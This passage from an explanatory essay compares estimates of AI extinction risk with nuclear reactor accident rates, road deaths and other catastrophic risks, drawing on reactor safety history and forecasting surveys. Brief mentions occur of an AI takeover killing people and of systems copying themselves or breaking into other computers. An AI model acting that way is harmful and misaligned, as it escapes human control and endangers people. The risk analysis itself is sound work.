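This sequence damages the core twice in a million reactor-years, provided the generators fail independently. But both might run on the same contaminated fuel, or the same technician might have set both up wrongly. Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Of the 2% chance that a generator fails, 0.1 percentage points are then shared and 1.9 are its own, and the chance that both fail is

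0.001 + 0.019² ≈ 0.00136,

instead of 0.0004. The sequence now damages the core about seven times in a million reactor-years. Shared causes account for only one failure in twenty, yet they more than triple the risk.

Shared causes of failure also make extra equipment much less useful. With independent failures, a third generator would cut the frequency fiftyfold, to 4 in 100 million. If the shared causes disable the third generator too, the frequency falls only from about 6.8 to 5 in a million.

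At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, nearly the whole sequence had one cause. An earthquake cut the outside power, a tsunami flooded the backup generators or their switchgear, and damage to the area made it very hard to restore power in time. Suppose the imaginary plant stands on a coast where such a wave comes once in 1,000 years and always leads to core damage. The wave would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage per year, about 150 times as much as the original sequence. An engineer who forgot the wave could do every multiplication correctly and still report 7 in a million.

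Carlsmith's steps and the safeguards described by Cappelen and colleagues have the same weakness, but engineers can deal with it more easily. They can check maintenance records for failures that happened in pairs, or walk through a plant and notice that both generators are in the same basement.

### A one-in-a-million belief

Earlier estimates of reactor risk had varied far more than P(doom) does now. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 government study which found that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts how likely this was. It reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew. In the 1960s it tried to calculate the probability. One estimate, based on very limited operating data, was that a major accident was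 no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the commission didn't publish them.

General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, estimated the chance of an accident in which a reactor fails to shut down when it needs to at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense".

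In 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a study based on fault trees. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. The commission went ahead, partly because it hoped to convince the public that reactors were safe. The work took three years, about 60 people and $4 million.

According to Wellock, Rasmussen said in May 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work, that he expected to confirm the traditional estimate of a one in a million chance of a core melt per reactor-year. His team's draft report of August 1974 put the chance at 1 in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher, and the final report rounded this to 1 in 20,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, rather than from the huge pipe breaks that designers had worried about. This is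 a good argument for the method, because data about ordinary parts and people showed that a number experts had repeated for years was much too low.

### Reactors and meteorites

The study's executive summary was more reassuring than its core melt figure because it concluded that most core melts would harm hardly anyone. To estimate how many people an accident might kill, the team assessed 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and population. For 100 reactors together, it put the chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year. According to the summary, a meteorite was equally likely to hit an American population centre and kill as many, and fires, plane crashes and other familiar accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

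The comparison included only people who died soon after the accident. The same summary says elsewhere that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which is probably a few thousand in total. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the chance of the meteorite. The summary found these cancers unimportant because they would be hard to detect among the 17,000 a year that the same population would have anyway, but that doesn't make them less deadly.

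The summary also presented counted frequencies, such as that of plane crashes, alongside reactor probabilities that came from a long chain of models. It said its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

### The review and the withdrawal

After critics attacked the study and members of Congress complained, the NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included earlier critics and defenders of the study. After a year, they reported that they couldn't tell whether the core melt probability was too high or too low, but were certain that the stated range of uncertainty was too narrow.

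The study did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, so it overstated the risk. It also dealt poorly with multiple failures that share a cause, which probably led it to understate the risk. Lewis and colleagues also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, and pointed out that nobody can prove a fault tree is complete. They thought the executive summary described the report poorly and had contributed to its misuse.

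The Lewis committee still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Operating experience alone can show only that core melts are rarer than a certain rate, and one member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that the method could establish a much lower rate with high confidence. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, had done its own reviews of the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* finds that the two mostly agreed, but argues that the study's estimates were too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were more likely too pessimistic.

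The NRC accepted the Lewis report on January 18, 1979. It withdrew any past endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Staff who compared the risk from reactors with other risks now had to mention the wide uncertainty. They could still use the study's method to rank possible accidents or compare designs, and the NRC supported using it more widely.

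News coverage left out much of this. Science News condemned the whole study in its headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), while the NRC was telling a correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for the study itself.

Two months later, on March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water slowly escaped. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect this. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers and restored much of its reputation, but a single accident couldn't show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right.

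Some critics never accepted the method. In a report from about 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that risk assessments assumed plants always followed the safety rules, although inspectors and operators reported more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assumed that ageing did no damage and that the steel vessel around the core couldn't fail, yet the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had closed because its vessel had become brittle. Better data about pumps would not correct these errors, because the trees leave out violations, ageing and vessel failure.

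### How safe regulators want reactors to be

In 1986 the NRC adopted two goals: a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The *Reactor Safety Study* put an American's chance of dying in any kind of accident in 1969 at about 1 in 1,600, so the first goal would have allowed a nuclear risk of about 1 in 1.6 million per year.

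These goals are hard to apply directly because a calculated death toll depends on wind, evacuation and where people live. Regulators therefore also use benchmarks for core damage and for large releases of radioactivity. *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), a memorandum recording the NRC's decisions, gives the core damage benchmark. NRC (1997) gives one for large early releases, which would reach people before they could leave. *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) contains similar targets from advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

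| Benchmark or target | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (early releases) |
| IAEA advisers, existing plants | below about 1 in 10,000 | at least ten times rarer than core damage |
| IAEA advisers, future plants | at most 1 in 100,000 | designers should practically eliminate large early releases |

None of these numbers is a legal limit. The NRC told its staff not to use them as licensing requirements because risk assessments were still too uncertain. The IAEA's member states never adopted its advisers' report as a safety standard. Plants get their licences by meeting detailed engineering rules, and the probabilities help regulators judge whether those rules are strict enough. The benchmarks seem stricter than the health goals, since EPRI finds wide margins between the two.

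The benchmarks apply to each reactor separately. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, and if each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, core damage would occur at one of them about every 24 years on average.

Most operators and manufacturers claim lower probabilities. By 1990 the industry was aiming for 1 in 100,000 in new designs. Japanese utilities now report between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for their operating reactors. Westinghouse claims about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. GE Hitachi claims about 1 in 60 million for its ESBWR, but that figure covers only failures that start inside the plant while it runs at full power.

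Operating experience can't confirm such numbers. If the true rate of core damage is *a* per reactor-year, the chance of no core damage in *n* reactor-years is about e^(−*an*), which falls to 5% when *an* = 3. So it would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage to show with 95% confidence that a design's rate is below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. To support Westinghouse's claim with the same confidence, a fleet as large as today's, made up entirely of AP1000s, would have to run for about 14,000 years without core damage.

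### Counting melted cores

The calculations can now be compared with the operating record of the world's reactors as a group. By 1999, according to the IAEA's advisers, power reactors had operated for about 8,700 reactor-years. Between 400 and 440 reactors have operated in most years since, so the total is now about 20,000 reactor-years.

The observed accident rate depends on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three, because it destroyed three reactor cores. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 destroyed one each.

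| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Cores melted in those accidents, leaving out Three Mile Island | 4 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All cores melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and twice at Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

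Which accidents to count depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know how often the public is in danger can reasonably leave out Three Mile Island, where the containment building held nearly all the radioactivity. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry did so in 2012. They counted four melted cores in the 14,500 reactor-years up to then, or one per 3,625 reactor-years, and rounded this to a more cautious one per 5,000. Counting Fukushima as three events gives the right average number of melted cores, but it treats three meltdowns caused by one tsunami as independent. Some engineers would also exclude Chernobyl because it was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, although people who worry about bad designs and bad management would say this is the kind of accident to include.

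By any of these counts, the estimate of one in a million that experts believed before 1974 was far too low for the reactors the world built. Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 was much closer, at about a third of the rate of accidents and a fifth of the rate of melted cores. His study covered only American plants, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

If the risk were at the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and three or more about a third of the time, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 0.1%, so the world's reactors almost certainly weren't that safe on average.

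Today's reactors may be safer than that average, because operators changed their equipment and training after each accident. The advisers' report gives 4,600 reactor-years of operation by 1988, with two accidents, or one per 2,300 reactor-years. In the roughly 15,400 reactor-years since, the only accident has been Fukushima. The accident rate has fallen almost sevenfold, but the rate of melted cores has only about halved, because three cores melted at Fukushima. Even the sevenfold fall is weak evidence that reactors have become safer, because if the rate had never changed, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least two of the three accidents happening in the first 4,600 reactor-years.

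## What happens when AI estimates are set beside nuclear accidents and everyday dangers?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI falls far short of the safety standard that nuclear power has to meet. In a late 2025 interview for Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

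### Checking the sum

Russell didn't say which estimate of AI risk he compared with these limits, but both of his ratios imply a risk of 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times 1 in 100 million and a million times 1 in a billion. A 10% risk spread over a century comes to almost exactly that. Whitworth mentions estimates of 10% from Google's head, Sundar Pichai, 20% from Musk and 25% from Amodei, all without a deadline, so Russell may have taken the lowest and assumed a century. If the 10% covers only ten years, as Hubinger's does, every ratio is ten times higher.

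| Annual limit | 10% over ten years (1.05% a year) | 10% over a century (0.105% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC benchmark for core damage) | 105 times the limit | 10.5 times |
| 1 in 10 million (Russell, meltdown) | 105,000 times | 10,500 times |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell, extinction) | about 1 million times | 105,000 times |
| 1 in a billion (Russell, extinction, stricter) | about 10 million times | about 1 million times |

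Russell has since quoted much larger ratios. According to Koch, in *Germansplaining*, he told a conference in Munich that the acceptable risk was 1 in a million for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction. He compared the extinction figure with the 1 in 10 that some chief executives acknowledge and said we are off by a factor of 10 million. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports a factor of "10 to 50 million", after Russell said engineers at the leading companies had told him the risk was 60 or 70%.

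These larger ratios seem to come from dividing a total risk by an annual limit. *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (Bartlett, 2025), a podcast interview, confirms that Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is per year. Dividing 10% by that limit gives a valid ratio of 10 million only if the 10% risk falls within a single year. If it covers a decade, the Munich ratio is about ten times too high, and if it covers a century, nearly a hundred times. A 70% risk over ten years would be 11 million times the annual limit, rather than 70 million.

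Even with the units corrected, almost every published estimate of AI risk exceeds Russell's limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, nearly 5,000 times the looser limit for extinction. LeCun's 0.01%, the lowest figure from a well-known researcher, would be 100 times that limit if spread over a century. An estimate falls within that limit only if it is below about 1 in a million for the whole century.

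Whether AI passes Russell's test on the public's estimates depends on how the question is asked. The public's median answer to the Forecasting Research Institute was 2% by 2100, which is about 26,000 times the looser limit. After seeing a list of rare events, the same people gave 1 in 30 million, which meets even the stricter limit.

### Which meltdown standard?

According to Mint, Russell said that nuclear plants in Europe must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million per year. The published benchmarks for core damage are much looser, at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Russell's figure is closer to what manufacturers claim for their newest designs, but operating experience can't confirm those claims.

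The comparison depends heavily on which nuclear figure is used. A 10% risk of AI-caused extinction over ten years, or about 1% a year, is 105,000 times Russell's meltdown figure but only 105 times the NRC's core damage benchmark. The ratio is lower still against the historical record of the world's reactors, at about 70 for accidents (1 in 6,700 reactor-years) and about 42 for melted cores (1 in 4,000). Even these lower ratios are bad for AI, since a reactor with a 1% chance of core damage every year would exceed the NRC benchmark a hundredfold.

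All of these figures are for one reactor. If each of the world's more than 400 reactors had the NRC benchmark risk, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 4% a year. That is about four times the 1.05% annual risk of human extinction from AI implied by Hubinger's minimum figure.

People can accept the reactor risk because nearly everyone would survive a core melt. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell estimated that Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars. Human extinction would kill about two million times as many people.

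An event's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Gowers uses this measure when he notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By this measure, a 1.05% annual risk of extinction from AI amounts to about 86 million expected deaths a year, and a 4% annual chance of another Chernobyl amounts to 160. The expected harm from AI is about half a million times greater, even though the event is only a quarter as likely, because extinction would kill far more people.

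Russell's limit for extinction risk looks lenient compared with his limit for a meltdown. In *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he sensibly told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. But his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown. If the limit tightened in proportion to deaths, 1 in 10 million for a Chernobyl would become about 1 in 20 trillion for extinction. Russell isn't committed to any of these numbers, however. In January 2026, he told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero, which would make it impossible to calculate a ratio between the two limits.

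### The same risk in micromorts

Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely true, but a reader will imagine 10% per flight, and Hubinger's figure is for a decade. Statisticians compare everyday dangers in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's 10% is an annual risk of 1.05%, which is about 10,500 micromorts a year, or 29 a day. During a ten-hour flight, the risk of extinction by AI would add about 12 micromorts, or 1 in 84,000, which is far below 10% but would still be a terrible safety record for an airline.

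*Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) gives an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 per year. The figure is a decade old but adequate for a rough comparison. It equals 106 micromorts a year, or about 0.3 a day, so a 10% risk of extinction over ten years is about a hundred times as dangerous to an American as the roads were then. The contrast with flying would be greater. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people see airlines as dangerous compared with cars "when they're really not". Writers often put a parachute jump at around ten micromorts, so someone would have to jump about three times a day to match the 29 micromorts a day from that extinction risk.

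The table adds some lower estimates of AI risk, and two figures for other accidents that come from the history of reactor regulation.

| Risk to one person | Micromorts a year |
|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, 10% over ten years | 10,500 |
| Extinction by AI, 10% over a century | 1,050 |
| Any kind of accident, United States, 1969 | 625 |
| Extinction by AI, tournament experts (3% by 2100) | 390 |
| Car crash, United States, figure published in 2016 | 106 |
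| Extinction by AI, superforecasters (0.38% by 2100) | 49 |
| Reactor accident, for a plant's neighbours, at the NRC's goal | 0.6 |

AI is about four times as dangerous as driving according to the tournament's experts, and about half as dangerous according to the superforecasters. Even the superforecasters' figure is about 80 times the risk allowed by the NRC's goal, and Hubinger's is about 17,000 times. The comparison with the NRC's goal is probably the fairest of the nuclear ones, because both numbers are one person's chance of dying in a year. It doesn't compare a single reactor with the whole world, or a core meltdown with a death.

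The table also shows that Russell chose a strict standard, since Americans put up with a risk from cars about 170 times as high as the NRC's goal for reactors. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," Hammitt told Broad and Metz. He thinks AI causes so much concern partly because people don't understand it or feel in control of it. But a 10% risk from AI over ten years would be a hundred times too high even by the standard of roads, which a sceptic could argue is a better guide than the reactor goal to what people accept.

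The 29 micromorts a day is an average over the decade, and hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high today. The AI rows in the table also leave out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. By Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's estimates, a person is about twice as likely to die because of an AI takeover as humanity is to go extinct, so the personal risk is higher than the table shows.

### Which way each mismatch tilts the comparison

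Road deaths are counted, reactor risks are calculated and can be roughly checked against three well-known accidents, and the risk of extinction by AI is a judgement. That judgement could be too high or too low, so the mismatch doesn't skew the ratios in a consistent direction, but mainly makes them look far more exact than they are. Replacing Hubinger's figure with the superforecasters' reduces the ratio from 105,000 to about 500, with the nuclear figure unchanged. The history of reactor estimates doesn't settle whether the AI estimates are more likely to be too high or too low. Experts' judgements of reactor risk before 1974 were much too low, but those experts worked for an industry and an agency that wanted to reassure people, while the AI insiders with high estimates are trying to warn them.

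The ratio of 105,000 compares the risk from all AI with the risk from a single reactor, which makes AI look about 400 times worse than a comparison with all the world's reactors would. If every reactor met Russell's figure of 1 in 10 million, the chance of a meltdown anywhere would be about 1 in 24,000 a year, and the ratio would fall to about 250. This lower ratio is the relevant one for someone wondering which disaster is more likely. A regulator deciding whether to license one company's system needs to divide the AI risk among the companies that create it. With five equally dangerous companies, each would be responsible for about 0.21% a year, or 21,000 times the limit for a reactor.

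Comparing AI with reactor accidents mostly understates how serious the AI risk is, because extinction can happen only once. If a limit on reactor risk turns out to be too loose, regulators have a chance to find out and tighten it. A limit on extinction risk has to be right the first time, since nobody would be left to correct it. That is a reason to make it stricter than expected deaths alone would suggest.

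Comparing annual rates can exaggerate the gap between AI and nuclear risk. A reactor's risk continues for as long as it runs, but many people think of AI as a single dangerous transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. If they are right, it makes more sense to compare total risks. A reactor at the NRC benchmark has about a 0.6% chance of core damage over sixty years. A total AI risk of 10% is about 17 times that, whereas the annual AI risk is 105 times the reactor's annual risk.

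A risk measured in micromorts is also the same whether people die separately or all at once. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, gives an example from his work on how people respond to risk. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but Sandman expects people to accept A and reject B.

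For anyone who cares about what happens after their own death, the micromort figure understates the risk of extinction, perhaps by a great deal. If eight billion people each ran a separate 1.05% risk, more than 80 million would die every year, an unprecedented horror, but the survivors could have children and carry on. If they all share one 1.05% risk, there is nearly a 99% chance that nobody dies from it this year and about a 1% chance that everyone does, leaving no next generation. Someone who cares only about their own survival would see no difference between the two cases. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, describes risk as a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He points out that the exposure here is, at most, all human life from the next decade until the sun burns out.

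Benthall's main criticism, though, is that "AI" is too vague a word for the hazard, and that people who talk about extinction ought to be precise. A reactor assessment describes particular pumps and valves, and even an unbuilt reactor has drawings. The extinction estimates mostly concern superintelligence, which has no design to examine. An engineer would expect an assessment made without a design to miss some ways of failing, as assessments of finished plants have, and that would make the true risk higher than the estimate. But people can still change a system they haven't built, or decide not to build it. Russell thinks a safe superintelligence is possible, by a "long, narrow, difficult" path that the companies aren't following.

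Russell overstated one part of his claim when he said that "our AI systems" are too dangerous to allow, because the estimates he relies on are about future systems, and Hubinger calls the risk from present models low. Russell was more careful with Handelsblatt, describing the companies' figures of 10% to 50% as the chance of extinction if they achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least equal to humans in every respect. He gave a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble burst. Multiplying that by a 10% risk gives 2.5%, a quarter of the 10% used in the ratios.

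That reduction applies only to the current boom, since Russell expects somebody to build AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts. His 25% also now looks low. He told Whitworth in the same interview that language models might have reached "pretty much the plateau", but progress in 2026, especially in mathematics, suggests otherwise.

An older version of Russell's argument avoids nearly all of these mismatches because it compares procedures instead of probabilities. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that AI developers should have to show regulators rigorously that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He thought "safe" was too vague to enforce, so he proposed starting with proof that a system won't do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers.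 This argument is less quotable than "a million times too dangerous", but disputes about the standard for European reactors don't affect it.

### The car crash comparison of 2016

A magazine has already had to correct a comparison between extinction and an everyday danger. In April 2016 The Atlantic published Robinson Meyer's *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), which reported that the average American was more than five times likelier to die in a human-extinction event than in a car crash. The road half of the comparison was sound. An annual risk of 1 in 9,395 comes to about 1 in 120 over a lifetime of 78 years. (Geier, covering the story for Fortune, turned 1 in 120 into 1.2%, but it is 0.83%.)

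The comparison used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. Over the same lifetime, that comes to 7.5%, nine times the risk from cars, so "more than five times" looked cautious. Meyer took the figure from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), which took it from the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change.

As Sandman explains, the Stern Review assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction for a modelling exercise, in a discussion of how much weight to give to people who will live in the future. It did not estimate the risk, but later publications gradually came to treat the assumption as fact. The text of the 2016 report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was accurate but easy to misread. A full-page quotation in the same report called it an "estimate", and Meyer's article then based its main claim on it.

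A critic on Tumblr traced the mistake. The Global Priorities Project, which had produced the report, published an erratum linking to the critic's post and got The Atlantic to correct the article. The correction introduced a new error by giving the assumption as a ".01 chance", ten times the real figure. The statistician Salil Mehta was less forgiving than Sandman, and accused the report of "egregious probability blunders" in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (2016).

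The definition of the event had also changed, from extinction in the Stern Review's assumption to catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population in the report. Sandman thinks this made the claim more cautious, since such a catastrophe must be at least as likely as extinction. That is right about the probability of the event, but a typical person has only a 10% chance of dying in a disaster that kills exactly a tenth of humanity, so the effect on personal risk is smaller than it seems.

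Sandman says that such mistakes aren't rare. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer program, which returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Newspapers reported this as the CDC's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

A 10% risk of extinction by AI over a century is 0.105% a year, almost exactly the Stern Review's assumption. Dividing it by the annual risk of dying in a car crash therefore gives The Atlantic's headline again, with AI about ten times as likely as a crash to kill an American. The AI figure has a better origin than the Stern Review's, since some well-informed people believe it and can give their reasons. But the comparison still divides a belief by a count of deaths, and the Tumblr critic's objection would apply to any headline that doesn't say so.

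## How does AI rank beside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids?

Comparing the risk from AI with the risk from reactors or cars means dividing one person's guess by someone else's calculation or count. It is fairer to ask the same people about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, using one definition of disaster for all four. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI in the 2022 persuasion tournament also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A forecaster's general pessimism therefore raises the estimates for AI and for these other risks, and much of its effect cancels out when one is divided by another.

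The best-known ranking comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Aird (2020) lists Ord's figures in a database of such estimates. The tournament's superforecasters gave separate estimates for extinction and for the death of more than 10% of humanity, and Rose Hadshar published their medians with the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2026 the institute put the 10% question to its expert panel and then to a group of AI models (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

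| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% die, by 2100 | Expert panel: over 10% die, by 2100 | AI models: over 10% die, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% (unaligned AI only) | 0.38% | 2.13% | 5% (10% if AI progress is rapid) | 12.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% | – | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% | – | – |
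| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% | – | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% | – | – |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9.05% | 10% (15% if rapid) | 19% |

The two pandemic rows are slightly less comparable with the rest because the organisers asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, without the months of debate that the other questions received. They did this because the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

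AI accounts for about 60% of Ord's total risk estimate and 65% of the AI models'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median panel expert attributes 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. The superforecasters' medians imply 24%, close to the panel's figure for slow progress. The superforecasters finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since improved much faster than they expected. By the panel's reasoning, this faster progress alone would now move AI up the superforecasters' ranking.

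The panel forecasts a higher risk from AI if progress is rapid, but about the same risk from everything else. Subtracting the AI median from the total leaves about five percentage points for other causes in either case.

The AI models' forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the institute launched in September 2026. Every week, four leading models search the web and submit probabilities, and the dashboard shows the median. At launch, their estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. Two weeks later, Harford put the figure below 5% in the *Financial Times*, so it may already have moved. The models can also find the published human estimates online, so their agreement with the experts is weak confirmation.

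### Mass death and extinction

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Dividing each extinction estimate by the matching catastrophe estimate suggests that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in 150 pandemics. These ratios are rough because each is one median divided by another.

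Nuclear war could kill billions of people, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one team of climate modellers that estimates a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, and another that expects much less smoke. Even under the higher estimate, about three billion people would survive, and the sky would eventually clear. Isolated communities could also outlast a disease, as the RAND team noted, but they might not outlast an AI that had already defeated the rest of humanity.

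The ranking also depends on the date. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050. Nuclear weapons are ready to use now, whereas most of the AI risk in these forecasts comes from systems that nobody has built.

Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the size of the dangers, and they agree less on the ratios between them than Hadshar claims. Their ratios of nuclear war to natural causes are roughly similar, at 10 to 1 for Ord and 17 to 1 for the superforecasters. But they disagree about AI, which Ord considers 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Part of that gap arises because Ord's estimates cover a broader outcome than extinction, one that includes permanent disempowerment. They disagree even more about engineered pandemics, which Ord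 considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters consider one-seventh as dangerous.

Ord and the superforecasters do roughly agree on nuclear war, but his estimate may have influenced theirs. Participants saw Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 in the tournament's nuclear question, and the superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear war was 1 in 1,350.

When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, and only in the survey after the tournament. They apparently thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to cause mass death, but more neglected.

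### How much the past can rule out

Extinction risk is easiest to put an upper limit on for natural hazards, because humanity has survived them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assume a constant annual risk, so humanity's chance of surviving a given number of years follows the same formula as a reactor's chance of running that long without core damage. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be 10% if the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, and one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. The true risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. This argument covers every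 natural hazard our ancestors faced, including any that scientists haven't discovered.

Only survivors can estimate extinction risk from their own history, so the past may look safer than it was. In the simplest model used by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, correcting for this bias loosens the limits on natural extinction risk by less than a factor of two. They argue that if natural extinctions were common, the few species that lived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it early, whereas humans developed it after a long history. The correction becomes large only if it was almost impossible for science to appear much earlier than it did, which they find implausible.

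For some hazards, geology and astronomy provide a separate check. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now worked out the paths of about 95% of them, which has lowered the chance ÓhÉigeartaigh reports for the coming century to 1 in 120,000.

Volcanic eruptions can't be tracked in advance the way asteroids can. Estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million years. Most eruptions of this size probably don't threaten human extinction, since people in South Africa thrived before and after the huge Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

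These limits depend on natural hazards being no worse for modern people than for their ancestors. Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, objects that modern civilisation is fragile in new ways. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

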